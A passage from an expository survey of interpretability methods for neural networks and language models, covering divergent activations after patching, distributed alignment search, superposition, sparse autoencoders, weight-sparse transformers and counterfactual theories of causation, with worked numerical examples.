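To check that divergence caused the first change, Grant and colleagues move the altered state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A states. This makes u3 inactive and returns the answer to B, which they take as confirmation. But that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the class A states, and the network would assign it to class B because all three units are inactive there. The same correction moves the second altered state to the same point and reverses that answer too. Both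 interventions therefore fail the check, although only one of them used a hidden pathway.

### Effects that appear only in another context

An intervention can also seem to work while it changes how the network will respond elsewhere. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a signal v that comes from another part of the network and depends on the context:

score for A = u1 + u2 + 0.5 × u3

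score for B = 0.25

score for C = u3 + v − 1

The answer is the option with the highest score, or A if A and B tie for highest. On natural states u3 is 0, so the answer can be C only if v is above 1.25. After the intervention on the first B state, u3 is 0.5, A and B each score 0.25, and C scores v − 0.5. If v is 0, the answer is A, as the researcher intended. If v is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and is the answer, although no natural state would give C at that value of v.

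Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To find every such change in a language model, a researcher would have to test the intervention in every context, which is impossible. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered states diverge and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

### Unnatural combinations of ordinary values

In the first altered state above, d was −0.5, a value it never takes on a natural state. A simple range check on each activation would have caught this, but such a check isn't always enough. Another example from Grant and colleagues has four neurons and the output

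y = n1 − n2 + (n3 + n4) / 2

whose sign is the decision. On every natural input n1 equals n2, so the two cancel and the decision depends on n3 and n4. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Patching n2 alone from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The decision changes to that of the second input, so n2 appears to carry it, although n2 has no net influence on any natural run.

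Every neuron here has a value it takes on a real input. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. Partial cancellation is more plausible, since the negative name movers in GPT-2 small regularly subtract part of what other heads add. Patching only one of two components that partly cancel then measures an imbalance that real inputs may never produce.

### When divergence does no harm

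Some divergent states make no difference to what the network computes next. If the next layer uses two neurons only through their sum, then raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has no effect, even if that pair of values never occurs naturally. More generally, adding a change v to the activations h has no effect on the product with a weight matrix W if Wv = 0, because

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

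The changes with this property form the null space of W.

Non-linear steps can also be unaffected by divergence. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one neuron, and that neuron's value always equals another's. Patching the first neuron from 5 to 1 makes the two values differ but keeps the sign, so the output stays the same. The network never reaches this state naturally, but the state doesn't mislead a researcher who wants to know which property of the neuron affects the output.

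Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. In the example of the sum, the change is harmless to a claim about the next layer's output but can mislead someone who wants to know how much either neuron contributes to it. A researcher may also create a divergent state on purpose, to test whether a direction has no effect on later layers.

Likewise, the unnatural activation of h2 in the three-variable example is a problem for a claim about how the intact network works, but not for a claim about the effect of deleting h1.

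### Distance is a poor guide to harm

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score the answers of language models, automatically flags divergent states. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the natural average, in units of the natural spread, and flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score. But a patch that works through the network's normal mechanism should also have a large effect, so this rule cannot distinguish harmful divergence from normal operation. The default threshold is also surprisingly low, since an activation with 1,000 independent entries typically lies about √1000, or 32, units from the average. Without some rescaling, the library would flag nearly every natural activation.

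Researchers need cases in which they already know the mechanism to find out which signs of harm are reliable. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to seven billion parameters. In the simplest version, they added 24 units, each with a threshold just above the highest input it receives on any test prompt. The units stay inactive on these prompts but can fire after an intervention. Switching them off shows whether the intervention's effect depended on them.

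The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen took the interventions that produced the intended answer and ranked them by their distance from the nearest natural state. If greater distance indicated the wrong mechanism, interventions that relied on a planted pathway would rank above the others. For pronouns, the ROC-AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than random ranking, so interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than the others.

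Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. This is partly because they chose how strongly the planted units act. Pathways that arise in training could be weaker and need larger pushes. The result still shows that an altered state close to natural ones can give the right answer without using the model's own mechanism.

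They had more success with a test of the later layers. After an intervention, they ran the model again and kept each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs that end in the same answer. If much of the preference for that answer disappeared, the intervention had relied on unusual activity. The test's ROC-AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, as with n1 and n2, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with similar natural ones helped in most cases, but not for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, where the ROC-AUC was 0.48.

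*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions on Google's Gemma 3 at one token position and, as a control, at the next. The activations moved about equally far from their natural values at both positions, but the effects on the model's expressed confidence were very different. This is good evidence that general disruption didn't cause the effects, though a hidden pathway could still exist at one position and not at the other.

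Shih and colleagues tested whether later steps use an altered value in the way the task requires. They trained models to apply a series of moves to a state and write down the state after each move. They then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The models' next step followed from the altered state 80% of the time for one set of rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% after random changes of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which would not happen if the intervention merely pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

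### How common are hidden pathways in unmodified models?

Liu and Chen also applied their range test to the four models without planted pathways. They counted the successful interventions in which neurons outside their normal range contributed more than a typical natural margin. These made up at most 0.8% of successful interventions for whole-activation patches, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS. On models with planted pathways, the same test detected between 80% and 94% of the cases in which neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of activations was unnatural.

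The low figure therefore suggests that the interventions rarely drove neurons to extreme values, but it is almost no evidence about whether they produced unnatural combinations of values. It also comes from interventions on the residual stream, most of which used values from a prompt that differed in a single property. Liu and Chen did not zero single neurons or attention heads, which can take a model much further from natural states.

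They found one exception in Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred DAS from using both the direction it had first found and the strongest direction of natural variation, 49 of its 154 successes in choosing between "is" and "are" depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. They treat these 49 only as possible cases of a wrong mechanism, because holding neurons within a range can itself cause later layers to compensate and exaggerate the dependence.

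### Keeping altered states close to natural ones

Methods that learn an intervention are especially likely to find hidden pathways, because training rewards any change that produces the intended answer. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen when researchers patch a learned direction. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of its successes on pronouns depended mainly on those pathways.

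One remedy is to change what the training rewards. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced earlier. For each swap, they collect natural states that already have the combination of properties the swap should create, and average them to get a target h*. For an altered state ĥ, the loss is

½ × ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ × cos(ĥ, h*)

where the first term penalises distance from the target and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Added to the usual DAS loss with a small weight, it reduced divergence in the seven-billion-parameter model without lowering the share of swaps that gave the intended answer.

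They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the directions that matter for the task. They made artificial activations for ten classes, with two relevant dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to classify them. DAS with the usual loss produced an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the relevant dimensions. With the new loss, the distance fell to 0.007 and the share of successful swaps rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. In a related test, training runs with less divergence tended to produce swaps that worked better on classes absent from training.

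Grant and colleagues admit that less divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. In their ReLU network, for example, a + b − c − d is exactly 0 on both natural A states, so u3 is at its threshold and even a tiny change in the wrong direction activates it. An average of natural states is also an imperfect target, because the network may never reach that average on its own.

Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the layers after the intervention. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the share of DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5% on pronouns, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they excluded the directions that the model really uses, DAS succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its successes still relied on planted pathways despite the penalty.

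Other researchers move activations along the shape that the natural states form. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop. Moving an activation along the loop from one day to another shifted the model's prediction smoothly through the days between. Moving it in a straight line across the inside of the loop made the prediction jump between days that are not neighbours. The average over all seven days lies inside the loop, so replacing the activation with this average could put the model in a state that corresponds to no day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports that straight-line steering pushed a model's predictions away from the intended distribution,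 while steering along the curve kept them closer to it.

Luo and colleagues use a method that doesn't require a known shape. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from Llama. After steering, they add noise to the altered activation and use the diffusion model to remove it, which moves the activation back towards natural ones. This made the steered text more fluent while expressing the intended concept just as strongly. But the diffusion model handles each token's activation separately, so it can't detect an unnatural combination of activations at different positions.

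These corrections make it harder to isolate a single unit, because returning an altered activation to the natural range means changing other neurons or directions along with the target. If those other changes also affect the output, the intervention is fat-handed. In the three-variable example, the only natural state with h1 = 0 has x = 0. A researcher can reach it by changing x as well, but the drop in the output from 1 to 0 is then the effect of a different input and not of h1 alone. No intervention that changes h1 in this example can both be surgical and produce a natural state. The conflict is weaker for a unit that varies more independently of the others, because more of its values occur naturally alongside the same surrounding activity.

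## Would a different kind of unit, or a more sparsely connected network, allow isolation?

Some of these difficulties may come from intervening on the wrong units. Neurons and attention heads are convenient because the program computes them separately, but ordinary training does not make a network keep each piece of information in its own neuron or head. Researchers have therefore looked for better units and trained networks with far fewer connections.

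### Several features in one neuron

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this is a city name". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and pieces of program code. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the usual explanation, which is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space and the directions overlap.

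Two neurons can hold three features this way. Let the directions be

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, the state is (1, 0) and the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. Features 2 and 3 work equally well alone. If features 1 and 2 occur together, each reading falls to 0.5. Such collisions are rare when the features are rare. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 0.03%.

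Suppose feature 2 is present and a researcher silences the second neuron. The state changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (−0.5, 0). The reading for feature 2 drops from 1 to 0.25, while the reading for feature 3, which is absent from the input, rises from 0 to 0.25. Silencing the first neuron instead would erase feature 1 wherever it occurs and weaken the other two by a quarter. Each intervention overwrites a single number but affects more than one feature.

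A larger network would not necessarily avoid this. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has more neurons than features.

### Intervening on a direction

If features are directions, a researcher can patch a direction instead of a neuron. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p be the amount of v in a state, found by multiplying the state's entries by those of v and adding the products. Patching from run A into run B gives

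new state = state in B + (p in A − p in B) × v

Changing a layer's activations along a direction v usually changes many neurons, in fixed proportions, and leaves the components perpendicular to v unchanged. This counts as an intervention on one variable only if the researcher treats directions, rather than neurons, as the variables.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. The researcher starts with an algorithm the network might be using. For the IOI task, the algorithm might determine whether the repeated name appeared first or second at the start of the sentence, then output the name in the other place. The researcher takes two prompts that differ only in the order of the names and works out what the algorithm would answer on one prompt if its "first or second" variable came from the other. DAS adjusts v by gradient descent to make the network give that answer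 as often as possible when patched along v. The share of swaps that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy. If interventions on the network always match interventions on the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

A direction that spans several attention heads can reveal information that tests of single heads miss. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for the name-order variable in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Directions trained within single attention heads had 0% accuracy. Heads 6 and 10, the layer's two S-inhibition heads, reached less than 20% together. A single direction in the whole attention output reached about 48%, and one in the residual stream after the layer reached about 70%. Patching only one head at a time would have suggested that the layer does not carry the variable.

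### A direction that works only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a successful patch can mislead. For example, a layer might have two neurons, h1 and h2, and output the value of h2. On real inputs, h1 varies but does not affect the output, and h2 is always 0. The table shows the result of patching from a run with state (1, 0) into a run with state (0, 0).

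| Patched | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The state (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 along the direction (1, 1)/√2. Adding that component to (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output. The two runs differ only in h1, which doesn't affect the output, but the patch transfers half of that difference to h2, which does affect the output and never normally varies. DAS can learn such a direction, and the resulting state is a divergent representation because h2 is never 0.5 on a real input.

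Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the MLP of layer 8 in GPT-2 small, which plays little part in the IOI circuit. The MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on anything later. They measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. Patching along the direction that DAS found removed 46.7%, but patching along only the part of that direction that can affect the output removed 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP gave −8%, which means it slightly increased the difference in favour of the right name.

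Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, object that this test would also reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. They use a three-neuron network from the original paper, with state (x, 0, x) and output 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Patching h3 from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. The part of h3's direction, (0, 0, 1), that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that shorter vector changes the output only to 1.8, so h3 would also fail the test.

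That result depends on leaving the vector at its shorter length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length changes the output to 5, so h3 passes. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has a connected part that points the same way, so it passes too. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in a network with one output. It is better at distinguishing directions in GPT-2's MLP, which outputs 768 numbers.

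Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. They point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later units ignore, so a faithful direction may include some of that variation. They would call the phenomenon a fact about the network's geometry rather than an illusion.

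For isolation, the result of patching the entire MLP matters more than the label. Swapping the names changes the MLP's activations, but copying the whole change into the other run does not favour the wrong name. The patch does produce the 46.7%, but only when the researcher separates one direction from the changes that normally accompany it.

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if a researcher splits a state into directions at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each direction add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. The sum is exact for a linear output, as in the two-neuron example, where 0.5 and −0.5 add up to 0. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the whole state's effect only if the rest of the state has an opposing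 effect on the output.

Such an excess is common. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that DAS scores a median of two to three times as much as whole-state patching on CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods. When they studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on film reviews, a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. They attribute the excess largely to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of it disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input.

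A direction isn't necessarily artificial just because its effect exceeds that of the whole state it belongs to. The excess shows only that the two effects differ. Similarly, the name movers in GPT-2 small have a larger effect on the right name than all the heads together, because the negative name movers counteract them. Makelov and colleagues found a modest excess in the residual stream after layer 8, where a direction they consider faithful removed 140.7% of the logit difference and the whole state removed 123.6%.

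### Fitting an algorithm to any network

DAS only rotates the activations, so each variable it finds is a weighted sum of them. The network may encode some information in a more complicated form, and causal abstraction allows any reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert activations into the algorithm's variables.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can itself compute the algorithm's variables, whether or not the network uses those variables.

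Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose weights were random. Such a model cannot do the IOI task, yet flexible maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on it. A researcher who saw only that score would conclude that the untrained model contained the algorithm. Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this problem, but the analysis then misses anything the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. They found that the maps needed for perfect alignment became simpler as training progressed, so a map's complexity may be evidence about what the model has learned.

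Even a perfect map may not be unique. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes x − x + x. The output is a copy of x, but either positive term could count as the source of that copy.

"Changing one unit" also means less with a flexible map, because changing one of the map's variables can alter every neuron in the layer, by amounts that depend on the whole state. The software still ensures that only one variable changes, but that variable belongs to a coordinate system that the researcher trained.

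### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders find many directions at once and need no hypothesis about a task. They rewrite an activation a as

a = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + e

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, each f is the strength of that feature, and e is the reconstruction error. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero on any one input. A researcher can then treat each f as a unit and set it to zero.

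The reconstruction error, e, complicates this intervention. If the researcher subtracts f1·d1 from the original activation, e stays in place and may still contain some of the information that feature 1 was supposed to represent. If they replace the activation with the reconstruction minus feature 1, they also remove e. Removing e affects the output without going through the feature, so the intervention is fat-handed. Comparing two runs that both lack e avoids counting its loss as part of the feature's effect, but it measures that effect in a network already disturbed by the removal of e. Luo and colleagues found that reconstructions worsened Llama's text predictions, which shows that this disturbance can matter.

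Overlapping directions cause side effects even when the error is zero. In the earlier example of two neurons with three features, if features 2 and 3 are both present, the state is (−1, 0), and interference lowers each of their readings to 0.5. Exactly removing feature 2 leaves only d3 and raises the reading for feature 3 to 1. A later unit that reads feature 3 would then respond more strongly, which could look like self-repair.

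The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes the same difficulty in the weights. Even if every feature were perfectly identified, the features would have to pass through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. Features that never interact on real inputs can then have strong effective connections, and artificially changing one feature could affect others through them.

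Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, also warn that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the method that produced the features. Training the model itself so that few neurons are active at a time avoids both this problem and the reconstruction error. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this for MLPs and reports that most neurons then respond to a single recognisable feature. Making the MLPs moderately wider can offset the resulting loss in text-prediction performance. But the connections between those neurons can still be dense.

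### Networks with most weights at zero

Removing connections reduces the number of routes around a unit. In a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons per layer, a billion paths join any two neurons four layers apart. If each neuron fed only ten randomly chosen neurons in the next layer, an average of ten paths would join them.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code under a similar constraint. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A node was one neuron, one channel in an attention head, or one read from or write to the residual stream. They fixed all nodes outside the set at their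 average activations.

The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

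The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in sparsely connected models are still connected to the rest of the model. The main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. A circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested has six channels with 283 connections. In this second circuit, attention layers 2 and 3 write nearly the same signal to one entry of the residual stream. Setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the model's prediction loss by 0.004 per token. Replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007, so most of the information removed by setting it to zero was information that layer 2 had already supplied.

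The best evidence for the nesting circuit comes from a prediction about the full, unpruned model. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, and so did similarly capable dense models.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on models trained on short stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one. About ten nodes were enough for the task of choosing "he" or "she", but the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

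Some nodes also changed their function once the search had ablated everything else. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. In another test, on sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero. The search had used only sentences with people of opposite genders, where a simpler rule works. Drori ablated nodes by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that setting them to their average values might have given more faithful ones.

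These failures come from the search, which ablates nearly the whole network at once. Drori does not take them as evidence against sparse training, but they do show that finding a small circuit isn't enough to establish what its nodes do in the intact model.

### Are single ablations cleaner in sparse networks?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this more directly by setting one weight at a time to zero and finding the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

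The researchers tested each rule by ablating the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then only where it applied. For a good rule, the first ablation should recover at least 75% of the lost performance and the second at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and hold up on ten new samples.

| Model | Connections | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
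| Gao and colleagues, Python code | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, short stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, short stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | Dense | 0.4% |

The two models trained on short stories give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. Ablating a single weight was about six times as likely to have an effect confined to recognisable places in the sparse model as in the other. Most weights in the sparse model still had no reliable rule, although the rules could refer only to nearby words and would have missed weights that respond to meaning. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The test doesn't measure interactions, so the effect of a weight with a reliable rule could still depend heavily on other weights.

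The study also shows that a neuron can be too coarse a unit even in a sparse network. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model appears to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights matter for different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Deleting weights from a trained network may not have the same benefits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned a vision transformer and found that its circuits became slightly larger as a share of the network. The pruned models also lost more accuracy than the dense one when the researchers ablated random nodes. Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, so their models had to learn to do each task with few connections.

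Training a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two. When they changed one node for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and converted that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. But in the dense model, this change moves the activations along a direction that involves many neurons, so the questions about directions apply here too.

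### Whole layers

A unit can be made large enough that no path bypasses it. Everything after a given layer depends on the prompt only through the residual stream at that point. If a researcher replaces the stream at every token position with its values from another prompt of the same length, the rest of the run is identical to a run on that other prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a set of states a complete cut. Patching it gives exactly the total effect of changing the input, so the pure and natural indirect effects are equal and the interaction term is zero.

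This works only for the whole stream. Ablating an entire attention layer, as McGrath and colleagues did, leaves a path around the intervention, as does patching the stream at a single token position. The positive and negative versions of one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching the stream at either word in layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the stream at the other word still came from the original review.

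Patching a complete cut explains very little. It gives the same result at every layer, so it cannot show where the model performs a particular computation. In the three-variable example, h1 and h2 together form a complete cut because the output depends on nothing else. Patching both from a run with x = 0 into a run with x = 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, with no bypass or compensation, but it doesn't show that h1 supplied the output and h2 was inactive. To find that out, a researcher has to intervene on the units separately, and then h2 can respond to a change in h1.

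## Which counterfactual claims can a single-unit intervention support?

Researchers usually report an ablation as a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If this head had been silent, the model would have given the wrong name." But a unit can be silent for several reasons, and the rest of the network may be in a different state depending on the reason. The table shows three ways h1 could have been 0 in the three-variable example, where the intact network outputs 1 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1.

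| How h1 comes to be 0 | Output instead of 1 | Output instead of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Free: a researcher overwrites h1 and lets h2 respond | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen: a researcher overwrites h1 and holds h2 at its original value | 0 | 0 |
| Backtracking: the input was 0 to begin with | 0 | 0 |

For x = −1, all three readings agree, so researchers don't need to specify which one they mean. For x = 1, the sentence "if h1 had been silent, the output would have been different" is false on the free reading and true on the other two. Anyone can compute the answer under each reading, so two researchers who agree about every run of the network can still disagree about the sentence if they use different readings.

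The free reading describes the intervention do(h1 = 0), and the frozen reading describes do(h1 = 0, h2 = 0), in the sense of "intervention" used by Woodward and Pearl. The backtracking reading does not describe an intervention in this sense, because h1 still follows its own equation. Philosophers call it backtracking because it involves reasoning from the supposed event back to what must have been different earlier.

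A backtracking counterfactual can be true of a unit that has no effect on the output. Suppose the network had another unit, n, that also copied x but fed no later unit. If n had been 0, the input would have been 0, and so would the output. Like the barometer's needle, n predicts the outcome without affecting it. In a real network, the backtracking reading may not have a single answer, because a neuron in a language model may be inactive on a huge number of prompts that lead to different outputs, or on none.

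### Lewis on dependence

Lewis's *Causation* (1973) takes up David Hume's remark about cause and effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In Lewis's theory, event E causally depends on event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis judges such statements by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "without C, E would not have happened" is true if E does not happen in the worlds without C that are most similar to ours.

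Lewis later argued that the most similar world usually shares our past until shortly before the event, then departs through a small violation of the laws of nature, which he called a miracle. Overwriting an activation is much like such a miracle, because earlier units keep their values, one equation fails, and later units follow their usual equations. Lewis's theory therefore supports the free reading, on which the output does not depend on h1 at x = 1.

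### Causes that make no difference

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers rely on this theory without accounting for its known problems. One is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would shatter it. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so the shattering doesn't depend on either throw.

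In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. Suppose the third neuron applies the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, to the sum of its inputs. If both inputs are 5, its activation is 0.99995. It falls to 0.993 without one of them and to 0.5 without both. Removing either neuron alone lowers the activation by less than 0.01, so a search that removes one neuron at a time would probably discard both.

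Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Units that support the same answer usually each add to that support, in which case removing any one has a measurable effect.

There is better evidence for preemption, in which one cause acts first and prevents another from acting. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that ordinary ablation would find the unit that acts but not the one it preempts. This is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, as h2 does at x = 1, removing single units finds neither.

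Missing even a few units in a search could matter. Mueller argues that the missing units may not be a random sample, because some kinds of behaviour may involve more redundancy than others. These puzzles concern events that either happen or don't, whereas the effects of units come in degrees. But the puzzles can still apply, because researchers usually include a unit in a circuit only if its effect exceeds some threshold, so each unit is either included or left out.

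### Holding other variables at their actual values

Most people would call Suzy's throw a cause even though the bottle would have broken without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, accounts for this by freezing some of the other variables. On a given input, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- X had the value x, and the outcome occurred.
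- There is another value x′ and a set W of other variables such that the outcome disappears when we set X to x′ and hold everything in W at its actual value.
- If X consists of several variables, no smaller group of them meets the first two conditions.

In the story, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks when we take away his throw alone, whichever facts W we hold fixed.

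At x = 1, h1 = 1 is an actual cause of y being positive, because setting h1 to 0 makes y equal to 0 when W contains h2, which we hold at 0. The inactivity of h2 is not a cause, because y stays positive for any value of h2 that a ReLU can produce.

If the outcome were "y is exactly 1", h1 would pass without any freezing, because setting it to 3 leaves h2 at 0 and makes y equal to 3. By this standard, nearly every head in a language model is a cause of the exact logit difference, since some value of the head's output would change that difference. A useful claim needs an outcome such as "the right name scores higher" and a range of permitted replacement values.

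Earlier versions of the definition also allowed other variables to take values they never had. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but nobody has poisoned it. The older versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison, but Halpern's new version does not. Restoring a head in a corrupted run is closer to the older versions, because the other units have values they did not have on the clean prompt. A large effect in that experiment shows what the head's output can do, which may differ from what it did in the clean run.

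### What the definition costs

Freezing h2 at 0 while h1 is 0 contradicts h2's equation. Halpern discusses a railway example with the same structure. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. But if we undo the flip while holding fixed that the train did not take the left-hand track, the train never arrives, which makes the flip a cause of its arrival.

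Halpern avoids this conclusion by excluding situations that are less normal than what actually happened, such as a train that does not go left when the switch points left. He introduced considerations of normality in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). But given that Billy throws, the rock story has essentially the same equations as the train story, and holding Billy's rock away from the bottle when nothing stops it from hitting is also abnormal. We therefore can't tell from the equations why Suzy's throw is a cause and the flip is not, or whether h1 is more like the throw or the flip. People also have few intuitions about what is normal inside a network.

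The definition gives a weaker result for simultaneous causes. If lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned down a forest, the two together are the cause of the fire, and each is only part of that cause. But if the model also includes a variable for whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a cause in its own right. Because the result can depend on which variables the model includes, researchers who divide a network into different units may reach different conclusions about the same run.

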